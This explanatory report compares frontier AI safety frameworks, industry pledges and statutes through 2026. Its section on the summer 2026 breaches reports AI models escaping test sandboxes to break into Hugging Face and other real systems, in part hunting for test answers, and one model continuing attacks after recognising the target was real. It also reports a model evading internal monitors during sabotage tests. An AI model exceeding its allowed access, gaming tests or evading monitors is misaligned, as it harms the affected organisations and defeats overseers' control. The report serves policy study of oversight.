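# Shared safety frameworks for frontier AI: industry self-commitments and statute

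## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they can be made binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe dangers it tests its models for, at what level of danger it acts, and what safeguards it then applies. One such danger is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks cover frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Each law or pledge sets its own threshold for what counts as a frontier model, and any threshold has to move as models improve.

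Most frameworks started out as self-commitments, which are promises a developer makes, alone or with others, without being legally required to. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds companies whether or not they agree. The two can be worded almost identically, but if complying becomes expensive, a developer can drop a self-commitment while a statute still binds it.

The research institute METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and the first company tried one out that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares them.

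### What a framework contains

The twelve documents differ considerably, but some parts recur. The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research and so speeds up the development of other AI capabilities. For each danger, the company usually sets a threshold, a level of ability at which ordinary precautions are no longer enough. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic training who wants to create a known biological threat.

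Tests then establish whether a model has reached the threshold. They have to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. If the model has reached the threshold, the company applies safeguards that protect its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and limit what users can get it to do. Somebody also needs the authority to hold a model back. METR found that nine of the twelve companies state conditions under which they would stop a release, and eight do so for stopping development.

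Here is a short invented framework, for a developer called Larkfield:

- Danger covered: attacks on the computer networks of water and power companies.
- Threshold: the model can break into such a network without human help.
- Test: before every release, testers set the model to work on twenty simulated networks. It has reached the threshold if it breaks into five or more.
- Safeguards: above the threshold, only ten named employees can reach the weights, and only customers who have proved their identity can use the model.
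- Who decides: the head of safety signs off each release, and a committee of the board can overrule her. If the safeguards are not ready, the model does not go out.

Suppose Larkfield's next model breaks into six networks, the safeguards need another three months, and a rival is about to release a similar model. Larkfield's managers could wait, or they could raise the framework's threshold from five networks to eight, publish the new version and release the model immediately. Whether they would face consequences for doing so depends on who enforces the framework.

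### Five ways to make it bind

| Way of binding | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company | Its own staff and board, plus any outsiders it invites | Reputation, and perhaps some staff and customers |
| Joint pledge | Several companies, usually with a government | Whoever the signatories agree on, possibly nobody | Public criticism and the government's displeasure |
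| Self-regulatory organisation | A body that the industry runs | The body's own examiners, sometimes under a government regulator | Fines or expulsion under the body's rules |
| Code under a statute | Companies and outside experts, within a duty that the legislature sets | A public regulator | Penalties under the statute |
| Statute alone | The legislature | A regulator or public prosecutor | Fines or court orders |

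If the framework is only company policy, Larkfield's rewrite breaks no rule. All twelve companies in METR's comparison provide for updates, with good reason, because knowledge of the risks keeps changing. They also make them. The comparison covered version 2.2 of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists version 3.1. An update can tighten or loosen a framework, and outsiders can do little more than compare the old and new versions and complain.

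A joint pledge makes the rewrite more awkward, since Larkfield would let down the other signatories and usually a government too. But a joint pledge is still a promise, and even the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed, creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

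A self-regulatory organisation is a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its own members. US stockbrokers have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine its members or bar them from the trade and answers to a federal regulator. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, wants something similar for AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the industry would pay for the body and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews of unreleased models would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of market access. That requirement would matter because a company can resign from the body as long as membership is optional. Critics worry about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules meant to restrain them to suit themselves. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the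 lawyers and security teams for a complicated certification process, while most start-ups do not.

In what lawyers call co-regulation, the legislature sets a broad duty by statute and other parties write a code that sets out how to meet it. Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Larkfield's count of networks would probably qualify as measurable, but its managers might have to defend the change from five to eight to a regulator, who can invoke the statute if their answer is poor.

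Legislators relying on statute alone could write the thresholds themselves, which takes technical knowledge that few of them have, or they could require companies to write frameworks and follow them. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) takes the second approach. It requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, but the company still chooses the numbers in it. If Larkfield released its model while its published framework still contained "five or more", it would be breaking the law. If it changed the text first, whether the release was legal would depend on the statute's rules on amendments.

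A statute that lets each company pick its own threshold may restrain Larkfield less than an industry body that controls who can sell, so the table is not ordered from weak to strong.

### Developers, civil society and legislators

Developers are hard to leave out of rule-writing because they know how the models work and, more importantly, control access to them. An unreleased model stays on its developer's computers, so outsiders can test it only if the developer agrees or a law requires it. Developers also have the most money at stake in what the rules say.

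Civil society means organisations that are neither companies nor governments, such as research institutes, campaign groups, charities and unions. They bring independence. In August 2026 the White House agreed a voluntary scheme with leading developers for government review of new models, and decided not to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Nolan reported the dispute in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). But independence is of limited use without access, and a group like METR can examine a company from the inside only with the company's permission.

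Legislators can compel companies by law, whereas a company can decline a research institute's invitation. They can also decide who does the oversight and whether the public can see it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, argued in the same dispute that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But legislators rely heavily on developers and civil society groups for the technical content of a rule.

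### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident".

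OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which described the breach as a "warning shot". The company acknowledged that no human had directed the models' actions. It also acknowledged that one of its teams had seen some of the behaviour in late May, but that the leaders who handled a first security incident in early July had not understood how far it went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed its next model, Astra.

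The first disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces them to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing firm. The models were told that they had no internet connection when they did. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That seems fair for much of what happened, but one older model kept attacking after it had recognised that its target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

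On 6 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had behaved similarly, also in a test that involved Irregular (Osmonbekov, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). In July tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The total somewhat overstates the spread of these actions. Nolan noted that they came from a few connected behaviours and that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access.

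These incidents were awkward for safety frameworks because developers rely on tests to find out whether a model is dangerous, and here the tests caused the damage. The model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule that takes effect only at release would not have covered it. The public learned of Anthropic's incidents because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found.

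### The calls to slow down

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

By September several company leaders supported slower development without the qualifier "in case". Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of it on the morning of Saturday 12 September. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, endorsed the essay an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed at half past twelve and Hassabis in the evening, according to Berkowitz's chronology in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

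In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He did not propose halting training. He had two reasons. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of models with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

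His plan has three steps, which rely on different ways of making commitments binding. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check its promises and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law hinders such agreements. The third step would be coordination with authoritarian states, above all China. Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised that OpenAI would follow. He added that the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

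Some critics doubted the promises. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise the effort was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this point in his essay, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant.

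The White House accord came seventeen days after the essay. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves". In November Amodei asked for a statute. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines one that covers risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and the pacing of frontier development in general. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, though still as a voluntary commitment.

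## Company safety policies and pledges, and how well they have been kept

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times on its own authority by the time Amodei asked for a statute in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. OpenAI has also rewritten its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has rewritten its Frontier Safety Framework. How much such a framework restrains a company depends on who can change it and on how much the company can do without changing it.

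### Who decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list what changed, but outsiders have no right to comment beforehand.

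The chief executive and the officer also decide whether the company's models are safe enough. Every three to six months Anthropic's own experts write a Risk Report on the models, the two approve it, and the board and the trust hear about it afterwards. But the board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the danger anyway. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and about once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not assess "substantive outcomes".

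OpenAI's management has more discretion. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or his delegate decides, and can do so without involving the group. Management also appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document about its legal duties and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

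The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's safety framework requires an advisory group but sets no minimum number of testing staff, so even if OpenAI did disband the team, it might not have breached the framework.

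Google DeepMind's third version, from September 2025, likewise leaves the decisions to governance bodies inside the company.

### What happens if a rival is careless

A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if it judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. OpenAI judges the risk itself, but others would at least learn from the announcement that it was using the clause.

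Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its safety framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic has changed its position most. In its first policy, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations, because if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

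An appendix to the policy keeps some promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that dramatically speeds up AI research) and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every rival at or near that level has contained the risk, Anthropic will match their overall safety or delay until it can.
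- If one rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, neither of the first two conditions holds, so Anthropic has not promised to delay, although it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the appendix does not cover. Anthropic would also lose the most customers by delaying in this situation.

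Anthropic's change is defensible. Few people would have relied on a company to stop alone for a year while its competitors took the market, and a promise has little value if nobody believes it. But the old promise was useful because it did not depend on what other companies did. If every leading developer makes its precautions depend on the others, one careless company can weaken everyone's precautions.

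### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Both |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Tracks AI that improves itself as a separate danger; removes persuasion; adds the clause on rivals | Both |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Excludes more kinds of insider from those its security must withstand | Looser |
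| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Adds harmful manipulation as a danger | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Drops the unconditional pause; adds Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals | Both |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report | Tighter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; requires disclosure of redactions | Both |

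Within five months of each other, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its safety framework and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle the problem through other policies.

The timing of some changes looks suspicious. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened the rule on insiders in one of its security standards. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. That may be right, but Anthropic would have found it easier to persuade people if it had made the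 decision a year earlier.

The threshold for automated AI research has been harder to settle. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by nine. A year at double the pace would bring two years' worth of growth, multiplying it by 81. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress rather than the productivity of researchers. In July it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

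METR then reviewed the relevant part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, with access to extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported from the filing that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

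On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The narrower wording did not stop the company from declaring the threshold met and holding back products it could have sold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the earlier wording would have made it do either sooner.

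### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework has two levels of danger, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The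 largest planned run was still on hold. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The rating still used the 2025 wording of the threshold. Astra was on sale two days later.

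It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its commitments. It never completely halted development, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. But OpenAI could argue that it did not rate Astra Critical until 1 September, and that by then it had worked out what safeguards it needed. OpenAI had also written only that it expected to update the framework.

The rule for release is vaguer still. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Further filtering and monitoring are supposed to catch what gets through. Yet OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledged that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors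 when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Because the rule sets no threshold, readers cannot check whether these results meet it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made the same complaint about the 2025 text, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

### The joint pledges of 2023 and 2024

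Companies also made joint promises, starting before most of them had a safety framework. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The sixteen companies promised to test new models for serious dangers before release, using both their own staff and outsiders, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights from theft and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research the risks AI poses to society and to build AI that helps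 with society's greatest challenges. Most of the promises had no deadline. The commitments were to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul on 21 May 2024, were easier to check. The signatories came from several continents and included Samsung, Mistral, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it the thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

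By METR's count, eight of the twenty eventual signatories still had no published framework in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, met the deadline with a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

### What the scoring studies found

The fullest check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

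The study measured whether the public could tell that a company had kept its promise, and on security the public mostly could not. Any of the eleven companies that scored zero may still protect its weights well without disclosing how, partly to avoid helping thieves.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the quality of the twelve frameworks that companies published after Seoul, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would accept or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which makes the stopping conditions that METR found in most of the frameworks less reassuring.

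The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against unchecked AI development, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies and 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of AI much more capable than people. The institute has argued for pausing the most powerful systems' development, so it is probably a strict grader. Its index also covers conduct that no company ever promised, so it is a poor measure of whether companies keep their pledges.

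### Broken promises and vague ones

Some promises plainly failed. The Seoul deadline passed without a framework from several signatories, and xAI missed the date it had set for itself.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of several failures to meet its own safety policy, and the list remains in the revision log of Anthropic (2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the margin the policy required, which was meant to let Anthropic catch a danger while models were still well short of it. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for the three-day delay. Its new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the specific margin. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed testing and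 that nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence, which are sensible reasons. Even so, the company had missed its own requirements and then relaxed them, and outsiders would have had trouble spotting the lapses if Anthropic had not disclosed them.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 is a borderline case. The model was available to the public for weeks before Google published a report on its safety, but Google considered the release experimental. In August 2025, sixty UK parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments. The companies that signed the commitments had never agreed on whether they covered experimental releases, so it is unclear whether Google broke them.

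Many other promises are too vague for anyone to show that a company has broken them. For example, companies have promised to research AI's risks to society without specifying how much research they will do. Anthropic openly describes the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

One of those goals is easier to check than most of the commitments because it had a deadline and a standard for comparison, so a failure could have been visible. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wanted to have an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, by the company's own assessment, after a comparison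 with bounties that ran from April to September.

### How good is the case for self-commitments?

Supporters of self-commitments can point to their speed. OpenAI went public about Astra the morning after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it tightened its controls faster than any legislature could have written a rule. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company would be unlikely to commit that much if it did not take its framework seriously, although the Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI a strong motive.

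Company policies also have the advantages of technical detail and room to learn. Anthropic adjusted its threshold for automated research twice within five months of introducing it, as people found problems with the wording. If the first version had been in a statute, regulators might have spent years enforcing a definition that the company itself no longer thought right. But the company also decides what to learn from each problem. Most of the difficulties described above led to wording that was easier for the company to meet, which was sometimes the right change.

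Voluntary company commitments have been most useful as a basis for later law. GovAI credits company frameworks with serving as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Poor scores on these commitments help legislators see which promises need clearer definitions or outside inspection.

Amodei also argues that companies can push each other towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. This is plausible for anything that a recruit or a journalist can see, such as a published framework or a delayed release. It should work less well for the protection of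 model weights, where most companies disclosed nothing that Wang and colleagues could score. Amodei accepts that competition can also weaken safety practices, and the clauses on rivals already set out how a company may respond if it does.

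## Agreements between the White House and the developers in 2026

When one developer is careless, the clauses on rivals give the others a reason to relax their safeguards. A joint agreement could remove that reason if every leading developer signs it and keeps to it. The White House and the developers reached two agreements in 2026. In August they agreed on how the government could review new models before release, and in September six companies promised a set of controls and audits. No law requires a company to follow either agreement.

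President Trump's administration initially promised less oversight of AI. It rescinded the previous administration's executive orders on AI and turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as part of a move from safety to security. Liu (2026), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, considers the executive order Trump signed in June an important shift because it established the first federal framework for reviewing frontier models.

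### The June order

Trump had planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but the administration pulled the text after tech leaders had assembled at the White House for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the order. Trump signed a scaled-back version in private on 2 June.

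*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, mostly concerns cyber defence, because new models had become able to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. Section 3, which deals with the models themselves, gave officials 60 days for two tasks.

One task was to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials. The other task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model is covered, and could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They would also jointly choose "trusted partners", such as operators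 of critical infrastructure, who would get early access to the model to strengthen their defences.

The tests measure only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme. The 30 days end with the release to trusted partners, and the public launch could come later. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the NSA has set the threshold sensibly or applied it equally to rival companies.

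The order explicitly rules out using Section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's tests and a review window that the government manages. If Congress later wanted to make the reviews compulsory, much of the necessary structure would already exist. BGR expected some people to object to the length of the window but called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

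### The unpublished August framework

Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August as the end of the 60 days. In July, the talks on release standards were partly about which version of a model the government should see. Nolan reported that officials wanted models as close to launch as possible, instead of early checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. Reviewers of a nearly finished model see what customers will get. But by then the developer has paid for the training and may have been using the model internally for weeks, so it will be reluctant to make large changes.

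On 4 August officials presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish the text, so outsiders know about it from people who were briefed and from press reports. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said that the framework did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national-security risk". A group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

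During a review, the government would reportedly hold the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit access by the developer's own employees. Limiting employee access could be a considerable sacrifice for a company whose researchers rely on its newest model. It would also restrict internal deployment (a developer's own use of an unreleased model), which many earlier proposals overlooked. But the restriction applies only to models that companies submit, which are those they are about to release. Reviewers would probably never have received the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

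Keeping the whole document secret is hard to justify. The government has a good reason to hide the tests, since a developer or a hostile state could use them to prepare. It has less reason to hide which kinds of model the framework covers, who reviews them and how a company can become a trusted partner. These are also the details competitors most need to know.

### Smaller and open-weight developers

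Only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the framework, according to Nolan's source. Smaller developers worried that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private with the government. Their concern was commercial as well as democratic, because customers could come to treat a voluntary review as a seal of approval. A bank or hospital choosing between two models might prefer the one the government had examined, even if the other was just as safe.

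This would particularly hurt developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The framework appears to leave them out. Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what a submission would involve. Some feared that customers would move to "government-approved" closed models.

Others saw an advantage for the same companies, which would face fewer regulatory obstacles than the leaders while trying to catch up. The exclusion probably helps an open-weight developer that wants to release quickly and harms one that wants to sell to cautious customers.

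It also leaves a large gap by the government's own standards. The open-weight models that worry US officials most come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and are close to the leading American models in capability. A voluntary American review could hardly have stopped their release, but by reviewing the models afterwards the government would at least have learned what they could do.

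### The accord of 29 September

The second agreement began at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in the last full week of September. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and their conversation led to the idea of a pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported this. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and sent round a draft. Huang helped gather support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

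On 29 September more than a dozen technology executives met Trump for lunch at the White House, and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Zuckerberg, Huang, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump also signed the accord and published it under that title that evening. It is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

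The accord fits on one page, with a second for the signatures. Its four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out in detail, are these:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should prevent models from hacking or from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
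2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems they find.
3. **An "independent external auditor" or evaluator.** This outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

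The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They accepted that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", but promised to take them whether or not that happens.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. Both companies had joined the earlier pledges. The accord is also narrower than the Seoul commitments because all six signatories are American. It does little to ease the fear of a careless rival, since a signatory could still cite Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer as one.

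The commitments cover how a company supervises its controls, but let the company choose what those controls should achieve. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that wanted to raise its threshold from five networks to eight, could do so without breaching the accord. Its internal team would confirm that the testers had run the tests, the auditor would confirm that the safeguards switched on at eight networks, and the board committee would read both reports. The committee might object to the new threshold, but the accord would not require it to.

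*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that some of the signatories were already doing part of this or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, already had an outside party check its procedures about once a year. The board committee could be a more important addition. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A committee that hears directly from the people running the controls would make it harder for managers to overlook such a warning, at least if its members are willing to contradict those managers.

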